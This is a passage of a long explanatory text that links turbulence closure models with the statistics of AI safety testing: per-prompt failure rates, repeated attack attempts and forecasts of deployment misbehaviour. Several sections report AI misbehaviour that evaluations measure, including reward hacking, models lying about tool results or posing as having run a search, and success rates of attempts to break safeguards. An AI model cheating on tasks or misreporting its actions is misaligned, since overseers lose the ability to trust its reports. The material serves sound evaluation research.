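Stephen Pope, an engineer at Cornell University, developed this approach for turbulent flames. Reaction rates depend so steeply on temperature that a rate calculated from the mean temperature can be badly wrong. The reaction term in the equation for the probability density is exact, but molecular mixing and pressure fluctuations still need models. They depend on the surrounding fluid, and the density at one point contains no information about neighbouring points.

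A density over temperature and dozens of chemical species has too many dimensions for an ordinary grid, so programs represent it with simulated particles, each with its own temperature and composition. A simple mixing model moves every particle towards the local average at the same proportional rate. That narrows the distribution without changing its shape, whereas real mixing changes the shape too. Rare states are also easy to miss. If a grid cell contains 100 independent particles, a state with a probability of one in 10,000 will be absent about 99 percent of the time.

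A cheaper method is to compute only the mean and variance and to presume the shape of the distribution. In flames where fuel and air enter separately, engineers often do this for the mixture fraction Z, which is the share of the local mass that came from the fuel stream. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

Zᵃ⁻¹(1 − Z)ᵇ⁻¹

For a mean m and variance v, a is m[m(1 − m)/v − 1] and b is (1 − m)[m(1 − m)/v − 1]. The beta distribution suits a fraction because it lies between 0 and 1. Its curve can be a single hump around the mean or a U shape, in which most of the fluid is nearly pure fuel or nearly pure air. The program can then average the temperature, or any other function of Z, over the curve. (Researchers also use beta distributions in AI testing, to describe how the chance of failure varies between prompts.)

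In the methane cloud, how often the gas is flammable depends on the variance as well as the mean. Suppose the mean concentration is 2 percent and the standard deviation is 1.96 percentage points. The matching beta distribution has a = 1 and b = 49, so the probability of exceeding a concentration c is (1 − c)⁴⁹. The concentration is in the flammable range, 5 to 15 percent, about 8 percent of the time, and almost never above it. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 percentage points, the gas would be flammable less than 0.001 percent of the time.

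But the 8 percent figure depends on the presumed shape. A cloud that spends half its time at 0.04 percent and half at 3.96 percent also has a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.96 points, but is never flammable. The beta distribution is a reasonable guess for many mixing flows, but anyone who needs the frequency of a rare concentration has to check its tail against measurements.

Large eddy simulation keeps the larger fluctuations in the calculation. The program filters the velocity, which means averaging it over small regions comparable in size to the grid cells, and the closure model supplies only the subgrid stress,

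τᵢⱼ = filtered(uᵢuⱼ) − filtered(uᵢ) × filtered(uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are any two of the velocity components. Because the program computes how the filtered flow changes from moment to moment, an engineer can record the concentration at a point in the simulated cloud and count how often it passes the flammable limit. Pockets smaller than a grid cell remain invisible, as do the strongest bursts of dissipation. Refining the grid is expensive, since Yeung and colleagues estimate that each halving of the spacing takes at least 16 times the computing resources.

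The choice of closure also affects extremes that the grid is fine enough to represent. Common eddy-viscosity closures drain too much energy from the flow and leave out backscatter, the transfer of energy from small eddies to large ones. In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) looked for a better formula in two-dimensional turbulence, a simplified model of the atmosphere and oceans. Their algorithm chose terms from 930 candidates to match the subgrid stresses in full simulations.

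Earlier searches of this kind had found a formula proportional to the square of the filter width. It matched the stresses closely but predicted no energy transfer between large and small eddies, and simulations that used it became unstable. Jakhar and colleagues required their formula to match the energy transfer as well, and the search added a term proportional to the fourth power of the filter width. The resulting formula is the first two terms of a Taylor series, so somebody could have derived it by hand decades ago.

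Simulations with this closure reproduced both the middle and the tails of the distribution of vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins locally. The tails represent extreme weather in this simplified atmosphere, and simulations with eddy-viscosity closures failed to capture them. The new closure remained stable only when the grid was fine enough to capture more than 80 percent of the mean squared vorticity. So a closure model can preserve rare events if the simulation still computes most of the fluctuations. But two-dimensional flow lacks the stretching that intensifies vortices in three dimensions, so these results do not show that the closure would reproduce the bursts of dissipation described above.

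### When the mean flow is enough

Many questions do not involve extremes. The amount of water a pipe delivers in a day is the mean flow rate multiplied by the time, however much the flow fluctuates. The same holds for any consequence proportional to the averaged quantity.

A mean can also be good enough for estimating a nonlinear effect if the fluctuations are small. If the standard deviation of a wind's speed is a tenth of its mean, the average squared speed is only 1 percent higher than the square of the average speed, so average drag estimated from the mean wind is about 1 percent too low. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average squared speed is 25 percent higher. In *Turbulence closure modeling with Machine-Learning Methods*, Girimaji argues that low-order statistics cannot represent many critical processes in the fluctuations, even with the best data-driven models. Girimaji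 calls this the "curse" of averaging, but says Reynolds-averaged models predict elementary flows reasonably well.

Sometimes a physical limit rules out the dangerous extremes. If a vent releases a uniform mixture of 4 percent methane into clean air, mixing can only dilute it, so no pocket will reach 5 percent. An engineer can then ignore the shape of the distribution when assessing the fire risk from that vent.

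The average must also describe the conditions of interest. Treviño and Andreas (2006), in *Averaging operators in turbulence*, object that Reynolds averaging over time is appropriate only for steady turbulence, and that the atmosphere is rarely steady. If a wind blows at 10 metres per second for half an hour and then stops for the next half hour, its hourly mean of 5 metres per second describes neither period. Averaging over many repetitions of the same weather would avoid this problem, but the atmosphere can't be rerun under identical conditions.

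## What an average score over sampled outputs keeps and loses

The failure rate in a safety test combines results from prompts on which a model may behave very differently, and the rate alone doesn't show how much the results vary. Similarly, an hourly mean wind speed doesn't show whether the wind blew steadily or blew for half an hour and then stopped.

### From one prompt to an overall score

The per-prompt failure probability, written p, is the chance that one output sampled for a given prompt is a failure. It depends on the model, the judge and settings such as temperature. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, call it the latent failure probability. Angell and colleagues call it query risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability.

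A tester who samples n outputs to a prompt and counts X failures can estimate p as X/n. The tester then averages these estimates over the prompts in each category, and often averages the categories as well:

overall failure rate = average over categories of [average over prompts of X/n]

If every category has the same number of prompts and every prompt has the same number of samples, the average score is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs. Otherwise the order of averaging matters. In a test with 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about weapons, a plain average over prompts gives fraud nine times the weight of weapons, while an average over categories gives them equal weight.

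*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models on ten safety policies, using 25 prompts per policy and an AI judge that passed or failed each answer. Overall scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 percent. The average score across models was 95.7 percent for misinformation but only 24.3 percent for privacy and impersonation. Since each policy contributes a tenth of the total, a model could fail every privacy prompt and still score 90 percent.

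### Two models that fail 1 percent of the time

Suppose that model A fails on 1 percent of its outputs for every prompt, so p is always 0.01. Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the rest, so p is either 1 or 0. Both have a mean failure rate of 1 percent, but they need different remedies. A developer who finds B's bad prompts can block them, but blocking some of A's prompts leaves its failure rate on the rest at 1 percent.

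If a tester picks a prompt at random and samples one output, the score is 1 with probability 0.01 for either model, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. No other statistic of a single score can distinguish the models, because 0 and 1 stay the same when squared or cubed, so every raw moment equals the mean. The mean failure rate therefore fully describes the score of one random output, whereas the mean velocity of a turbulent flow does not fully describe the velocity at a point. But the mean failure rate leaves out how different outputs to the same prompt are related.

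With one output for each of 10,000 random prompts, the tester would expect 100 failures from each model, with the same random variation around that number. A second output per prompt would distinguish the models. A fails twice on the same prompt with a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001, so the tester would expect one double failure from A. The tester would expect 100 from B.

The variance of a single score has two parts:

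variance of one score = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) measures inconsistency within prompts, and the variance of p measures differences between prompts. These are 0.0099 and 0 for A, and 0 and 0.0099 for B. They always add up to mean × (1 − mean), so a single output per prompt can't separate them.

Real models show both kinds of variation. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83 percent. The models answered individual questions about small tables of data more consistently than individual questions about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. In safety testing, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 outputs received the same label. By that measure, 89 percent of the copyright-related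 prompts were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Larsen also notes that evaluations using popular sets of harmful requests typically test each prompt once, so their results cannot show this difference.

### What more samples per prompt reveal

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved a general result that covers models A and B. They studied what can be learned about a large set of coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads, from a few flips of each coin. If each prompt is treated as a coin, a tester who draws n samples per prompt can learn the first n moments of the distribution of p and nothing more, however many prompts the tester adds.

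The proof is short. For a randomly chosen prompt, the probability of exactly k failures in n samples is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × ⟨pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⟩

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, and the angle brackets mean an average over prompts. Multiplying out the expression in the brackets gives powers of p no higher than n. Two distributions of p with the same first n moments therefore give every possible count the same probability, so no analysis of the counts can separate them.

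To estimate the kth moment, the tester looks at every group of k outputs to a prompt, finds the share of groups in which all k failed, and averages this share over the prompts. For example, if three of five outputs fail, three of the ten possible pairs consist of two failures, so the prompt contributes 0.3 to the estimate of the second moment. (Squaring the observed rate of 3/5 would give 0.36, and on average this method overestimates the moment.)

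Two samples per prompt are not always enough to tell two models apart. Suppose one model has a failure probability p of 0 on half of its prompts and 0.2 on the other half, while another has a p of 0.05 on 80 percent of its prompts and 0.3 on the other 20 percent. Both have a mean of 0.1 and a second moment of 0.02, so a test with two samples per prompt could not separate them however many prompts it used. Yet half of the prompts are completely safe for the first model and none are for the second. Their third moments differ, so with three samples per prompt, all three outputs would fail on 0.4 percent of prompts for the first model and 0.55 percent for the second.

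Turbulence researchers face a similar sequence of moments, but the equation for each moment contains the next one, which is also unknown. An AI tester can measure the next moment by sampling one more output per prompt.

The problem is much older than AI. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) cites work by Lord in the 1960s on psychological tests, where each person has an unknown probability of answering a question correctly. Tian and colleagues applied their method to about 8,000 litters of puppies to find out whether some litters are more likely to produce males. The mean chance of a male was 0.497 and the second moment was 0.249, barely above the 0.247 expected if every litter had the same chance, so as far as the data could show, litters are like model A.

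Tian and colleagues also proved that, with enough items, their method recovers the whole distribution to within about π/n, measured as the average distance that probability has to move to turn the estimate into the truth. Because this guarantee has to cover every possible distribution, it is too weak for rare failures. With 100 samples per prompt, the error bound is about 0.03, which is larger than the distance of 0.0198 between models A and B.

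In practice, the mean settles long before the tester knows which prompts can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five outputs per prompt, 7.50 percent of the outputs were unsafe, and 771 prompts failed at least once. A separate run with 150 outputs per prompt gave almost the same rate, 7.54 percent, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once. The mean describes neither those prompts nor the rest well, because about 28 percent of the outputs on those prompts were unsafe on average, while the other 73 percent of prompts never failed in that run.

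The judge may have flagged some of the newly discovered prompts by mistake, since it agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample of 200 outputs. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in a thousand would flag about 14 percent of prompts whose outputs were all safe at least once in 150 outputs, though these errors would barely change the mean.

The limit that Tian and colleagues found applies only to the counts, and a prompt's wording can supply further information. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict failures from each prompt's text and first five outputs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not failed yet. The top tenth of this ranking contained 25.4 percent of the prompts that failed in the longer run, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 18.7 percent.

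### The case for the mean

The mean failure rate is enough for someone who only wants to know how many failures to expect. The expected number of failures in N outputs is N times the mean failure rate, even if the failures depend on each other, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to convert test results into expected incidents. In a million outputs, A and B would each produce 10,000 failures on average. If every failure does the same amount of harm, the expected harm is also the same for both.

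The mean also gives the chance of at least one failure, as long as every output responds to a fresh, independently drawn prompt. If the mean rate is m, each output avoids failure with a probability of 1 − m, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

For 100 outputs and a mean rate of 1 percent, both models have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful output. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is again about 63 percent.

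The formula can fail when the prompts are not fresh draws. If a company runs B on the same 100 prompts every day and exactly one of them is bad, B is certain to fail each day, while A still has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. The formula also fails for repeated attempts at one prompt, because every attempt has the same p.

The mean must also come from prompts that are representative of what users send. A fails 1 percent of the time on any mixture of prompts, but B's rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how often the bad prompts come up. A tester who knew the distribution of p would therefore know how far to trust the mean if users began sending different prompts. Attackers are an extreme case, because they choose prompts they expect to work. Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the highest p in a set of queries. It is 0.01 for A, and 1 for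 B if the set contains a bad prompt.

### Shared causes and irreversible harm

A faulty update or a new way to bypass a model's safeguards can raise the failure rate in many conversations at once. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 also had a shared cause, since they all depended on a misconfigured internet connection.

Suppose a model's failure rate is 0.5 percent on nine days out of ten and 5.5 percent on the tenth. The mean is 1 percent, so the expected number of failures in a million daily outputs is still 10,000. If failures were independent, the count would stay within about 300 of that nearly every day. With the shared cause, there are about 5,000 failures on most days and 55,000 on the bad ones. A company with enough staff for 10,000 failures a day would be overwhelmed one day in ten.

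More generally, if the daily rate has a mean m and a variance V, the number of failures in N outputs has a variance of

N × m(1 − m) + N(N − 1) × V

The second term grows roughly with the square of N, so in a large deployment even a small variation in the rate can matter more than chance differences between outputs.

Shared causes reduce the chance of having any failures. In the same example, the chance of at least one failure in 100 outputs on a random day is 45 percent, compared with 63 percent for a constant rate of 1 percent. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the chance of no failures, (1 − m)ᴺ, is convex in m. The independent formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure, even though it understates how many failures occur together.

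The difference between the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one matters when harm is irreversible. If the first failure destroys whatever is at risk, the expected number includes later harms that can't happen. For example, a 1 percent chance of ruin each year for 100 years gives an expected number of one, but the chance of ruin is 63 percent if the years are independent. Developers also lose the chance to correct the model, which they would have after a reversible failure.

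Even so, the chance of at least one failure in N outputs can't exceed N × m, where m is the mean failure rate, however the failures are connected. If a tester could show that m was below one in a billion, the chance of any failure in a million outputs would be below one in a thousand. So irreversible harm is not a reason to reject the mean, provided that the judge counts only ruinous outputs as failures. A rate that counts every failure equally doesn't measure severity, unlike statistics such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. But a rate as low as one in a billion is hard to measure before the model is in use.

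### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The strongest evidence that testers can forecast mean failure rates comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and lies about what a software tool had returned. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They later ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

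Since the sample reflects what users send, each kind of prompt gets roughly the right weight. The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and between 98.9 and 100 percent of conventional tests.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations held with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the coding tool Codex. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers settled on them before looking at the outcomes. They were not strictly made in advance, though, because the researchers had improved the method after the model's release. For the earlier models, the comparisons were retrospective.

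The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions against 16. They counted ties as wrong, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses among the large changes were ties on extremist content, where the test had found no failures in any of the models. The test therefore couldn't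 predict a change in either direction, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The results did not support the study's first hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p-value 0.66). That score measures how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures, so common kinds of misbehaviour can have a large effect on it. The simulation did worst on invented facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 replies when the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of them. It is therefore most useful when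 rates have changed, but nobody knows beforehand when they will.

The largest proportional error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change in the rate would have given a forecast of 11. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software, and expect to reduce it. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with the forecast, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

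Their data also show signs of shared causes. A misbehaviour's weekly rate typically varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Part of this variation is probably sampling noise. The researchers warn that updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison, but each update is itself a shared cause because it affects many conversations at once. A forecast of the mean can be accurate over two weeks and still be wrong for most of those days.

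OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily. The study's threshold for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour was higher, at about one in 35,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so little can be learned from finding none. All these rates are far higher than the one-in-a-billion rate in the example of irreversible harm.

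Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three recent models, based on about 100,000 sampled conversations, were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks than for the rest, probably because such tasks are scarce in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues had newer data for such tasks, and also simulated about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI's employees, using a language model to imitate the responses of software tools. When another model was given a real run and a simulated one, it misidentified the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close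 to the 50 percent expected from guessing. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in their replies to WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall scores too. They don't know which explanation is correct. If the second is, a model could improve its overall Petri score without becoming any less likely to do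 something serious.

### How evaluators report failure rates

Mean rates are still the usual way to report results. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 by its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and its rate of unnecessary refusals. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

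Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an independent company, uses different averages for different risks. For help with chemical or biological weapons, it gives the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. For reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, that average was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be the same whether the model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario, like model A, or in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which is closer to model B. A developer would want to know which before deciding what to fix.

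The same site reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the people, about 26 percent, ever succeeded, so the average success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

NIST's 2026 guidance asks evaluators to decide what their average is supposed to represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate may be the same number in both cases, but its uncertainty differs. For a test with M prompts and n outputs per prompt, the typical error of a generalised failure rate is

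√([variance of p + average of p(1 − p)/n] / M)

For a benchmark failure rate, the variance of p drops out, because the prompts are fixed.

With 1,000 random prompts and one output each, the typical error of the generalised rate is 0.31 percentage points for both model A and model B. Ten outputs per prompt reduce it to 0.10 points for A but leave it at 0.31 for B, because further outputs to the same prompts add no information about B. A better estimate of B's generalised rate requires more prompts. B's benchmark rate has no sampling error, even with one output per prompt. Retesting B on the same 1,000 prompts would therefore give exactly the same score, and a tester could easily mistake that consistency for precision about prompts in general.

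NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower error ranges than simple averages did. This precision depends on extra assumptions, usually including that question difficulties are normally distributed. Flame models similarly presume the shape of a distribution, which is useful in the middle but needs checking in the tail. The three benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, where failures are common, so the results do not show that the method would work for failures that occur once in 100,000 outputs.

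These practices are still new. When NIST requested comments in 2026 on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A response from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, calls accuracy necessary but insufficient and asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and uses twelve reliability measures taken from safety-critical engineering.

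## Repeated attempts on the same prompt

Someone who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and an attacker can automate thousands of attempts. Calculating the chance that at least one attempt produces a failure requires averages that the mean failure rate does not determine, and each further attempt adds another. This makes repeated attempts the closest match in AI testing to the closure problem.

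If N outputs to a prompt are independent, they all avoid failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging over prompts gives

failure within N attempts = 1 − ⟨(1 − p)ᴺ⟩

Researchers who study attacks call this ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts. If p is instead the chance of a correct answer, the same formula gives pass@k, the share of maths or programming problems that a model solves within k attempts.

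Models A and B both fail on 1 percent of outputs. A is equally likely to fail on every prompt, while B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Model C's failures are more concentrated than A's but less than B's. Its probability p of failing on a given prompt follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, whose mean is 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), or 1 percent. Half of C's prompts have a p below about 6 in 100,000, and about 18 percent have a p above 1 percent.

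| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% |

The three models differ in their chance of at least one failure only because the attempts share a prompt. With a fresh random prompt for each attempt, that chance would be the same for all three.

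A tester who knows only the mean rate m might estimate the failure rate within N attempts as 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, which is correct for A. For any other model with the same mean, this estimate is too high by Jensen's inequality, because (1 − p)ᴺ is convex in p. The tester would expect C to fail on 63 percent of prompts within 100 attempts, almost three times the true figure. Losing information about the tail can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. A tester could also make the opposite mistake by reporting the single-attempt rate of 1 percent as if it also covered persistent users. The true value always lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, with B at the lower extreme and A at the upper.

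Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also warn that applying such a formula to a pooled mean generally gives a different quantity. They describe averaging scores as coarse-graining, which in physics means replacing a detailed description with averages, as when a fluid's molecules are modeled as a continuous field.

Their data show that a change in the mean may reveal little about repeated attempts. They compared two versions of the model Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 business tasks in five groups. Further training had raised the average single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the group. By five attempts, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and by 20 they were almost indistinguishable. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already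 solve sometimes. The same can happen with safety training. If an update halves p from 10 to 5 percent on every risky prompt, the mean failure rate also halves, but the model still has a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts at each of those prompts.

### Why every attempt needs another moment

Multiplying out the formula for two and three attempts gives

failure within 2 attempts = 2⟨p⟩ − ⟨p²⟩

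failure within 3 attempts = 3⟨p⟩ − 3⟨p²⟩ + ⟨p³⟩

For N attempts, the expansion is

N⟨p⟩ − C(N, 2)⟨p²⟩ + C(N, 3)⟨p³⟩ − … ± ⟨pᴺ⟩

where C(N, k) counts combinations, as before. The calculation therefore needs every moment of p up to the Nth.

The resemblance to the equation dx/dt = −x² is clearer if one follows the prompts that have not failed yet. Prompts with a high p tend to fail early, so the average p of the remaining prompts drops. After one attempt, it has fallen by

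variance of p / (1 − mean of p)

A has zero variance, so its average stays at 1 percent. B's average drops to zero after the first attempt, because every bad prompt fails on that attempt. C's average drops from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. The next drop depends on the variance among the remaining prompts, which depends on the third moment of the original distribution. The drop after that also depends on the fourth moment, and so on.

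Cutting the expansion short gives absurd results. For C at 100 attempts, the first term is 100 percent, the first two add up to −395 percent, and the first three add up to about 2,400 percent. The quasi-normal approximation in turbulence similarly produced negative energies because it used moments that no real distribution could have.

Testers can measure only as many of the moments as they have outputs per prompt. Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, with n outputs per prompt, the counts determine the rate of failure within any number of attempts up to n. For more than n attempts, the counts generally leave a range of possible rates, and adding more prompts does not remove it.

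The range can be wide, as it is for the two models that a test with two outputs per prompt could not separate. Both fail on 18 percent of prompts within two attempts. Within 20 attempts, the model that is completely safe on half of its prompts fails on 49 percent of all prompts, and the other model fails on 71 percent. Within 100 attempts, the figures are 50 percent for the first model and 99.5 percent for the second.

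For some distributions, though, two outputs per prompt, over enough prompts, determine the answer for any number of attempts. If the outputs show that p has no variance, p is the same for every prompt, as in A. If they show that its second moment equals its mean, p can only be 0 or 1, as in B.

Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity using public data in which models had attempted each problem 10,000 times. They asked what someone could infer from only 16 attempts per problem, given unlimited problems of the same kind. For Llama 3 8B on a set of competition maths problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 16.8 percent, and the actual figure was 6.7 percent. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the highest possible value was about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the smaller model narrowed to between 6.6 and 6.8 percent,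 so sampling more attempts per problem can remove most of the ambiguity even when predicting results for far more attempts than were sampled.

Singh and Singh also give a rough bound that needs only one measurement. If a share S of prompts has not failed after n attempts, the share after k attempts lies between S^(k/n) and S. For model C, 78 percent of prompts have not failed after 100 attempts, so the share after 1,000 lies between 9 and 78 percent. The true figure is 63 percent. A narrower bound requires more of the data or an assumption about the distribution.

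### A power law made of exponentials

A useful clue about the distribution comes from how risk grows over many attempts. For a single prompt, the chance of having seen no failure falls exponentially. If p is 0.1, it is 35 percent after 10 attempts and about 0.003 percent after 100. But when researchers averaged over many prompts, they often found a much slower decline, a power law:

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ K × N⁻ʳ

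Once most prompts have failed, the left side is close to the share that have not.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how both patterns can hold. It used data from the Pythia family of small open models on 128 maths problems, and from several companies' models on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On each problem or prompt the decline was exponential, as expected. The power law came from a minority with a very small p, which needed many more attempts than the rest before one succeeded.

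They proved that the exponent depends only on the distribution of p near zero. If the density there is approximately c × pʳ⁻¹, then for large N

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ c × Γ(r) × N⁻ʳ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the aggregate implies a density of this form.

This is because, after N attempts, nearly all prompts with p well above 1/N have failed, and hardly any with p well below 1/N have. The surviving share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/N. When the density is proportional to pʳ⁻¹, that share is proportional to N⁻ʳ. For model C, r is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes only about 21 percent of the surviving prompts.

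For text-based attacks on HarmBench prompts, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving −ln(ASR@N) would take about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and four times as many for GPT-4o mini. These models date from 2024, so the exponents are weak evidence about current ones.

Llama 3 8B's attack success rate rose faster than any power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that all 159 prompts had produced a failure within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average. If every prompt has a p of at least q, the share of prompts that survive N attempts can't exceed (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls exponentially.

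By the same reasoning, the power law for the other models can hold only over a limited range of N. A test with 159 prompts averages 159 exponentials, and after enough attempts the prompt with the smallest nonzero p determines how fast that average declines. A tester also cannot always recognise a power law from limited data. Singh and Singh constructed two distributions that give identical counts for 64 attempts per problem, although one leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential.

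Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. If so, prompts from ordinary use might show a different pattern.

### The beta distribution as a closure model

A beta distribution with parameters a and b provides the missing moments. Its density near zero is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹, so it produces a power law with exponent a. It also has a convenient property: after N attempts, the p of the surviving prompts again follows a beta distribution, with parameters a and b + N. Their average p is a/(a + b + N), so two numbers determine the whole chain. For C, the average p of the surviving prompts falls from 1 percent at the start to 0.09 percent after 100 attempts. The resulting formula is exact if the assumption is true:

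failure within N attempts = 1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)]

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, proposed this method after finding faults in earlier ones. The usual approach was to plot success rates for small numbers of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. But the points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their errors are unequal. The early part of a curve can also reflect a term that dies away as the number of attempts grows. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried fitting a distribution instead, but they sorted the observed rates into bins. In a test with a known distribution, this put too much weight on very small values of p.

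Kazdan and colleagues fit the beta distribution to the counts themselves. If n outputs are sampled for a prompt, the probability of k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where B(x, y) is Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. This allows for the possibility that a prompt with no failures in 100 outputs merely has a small p.

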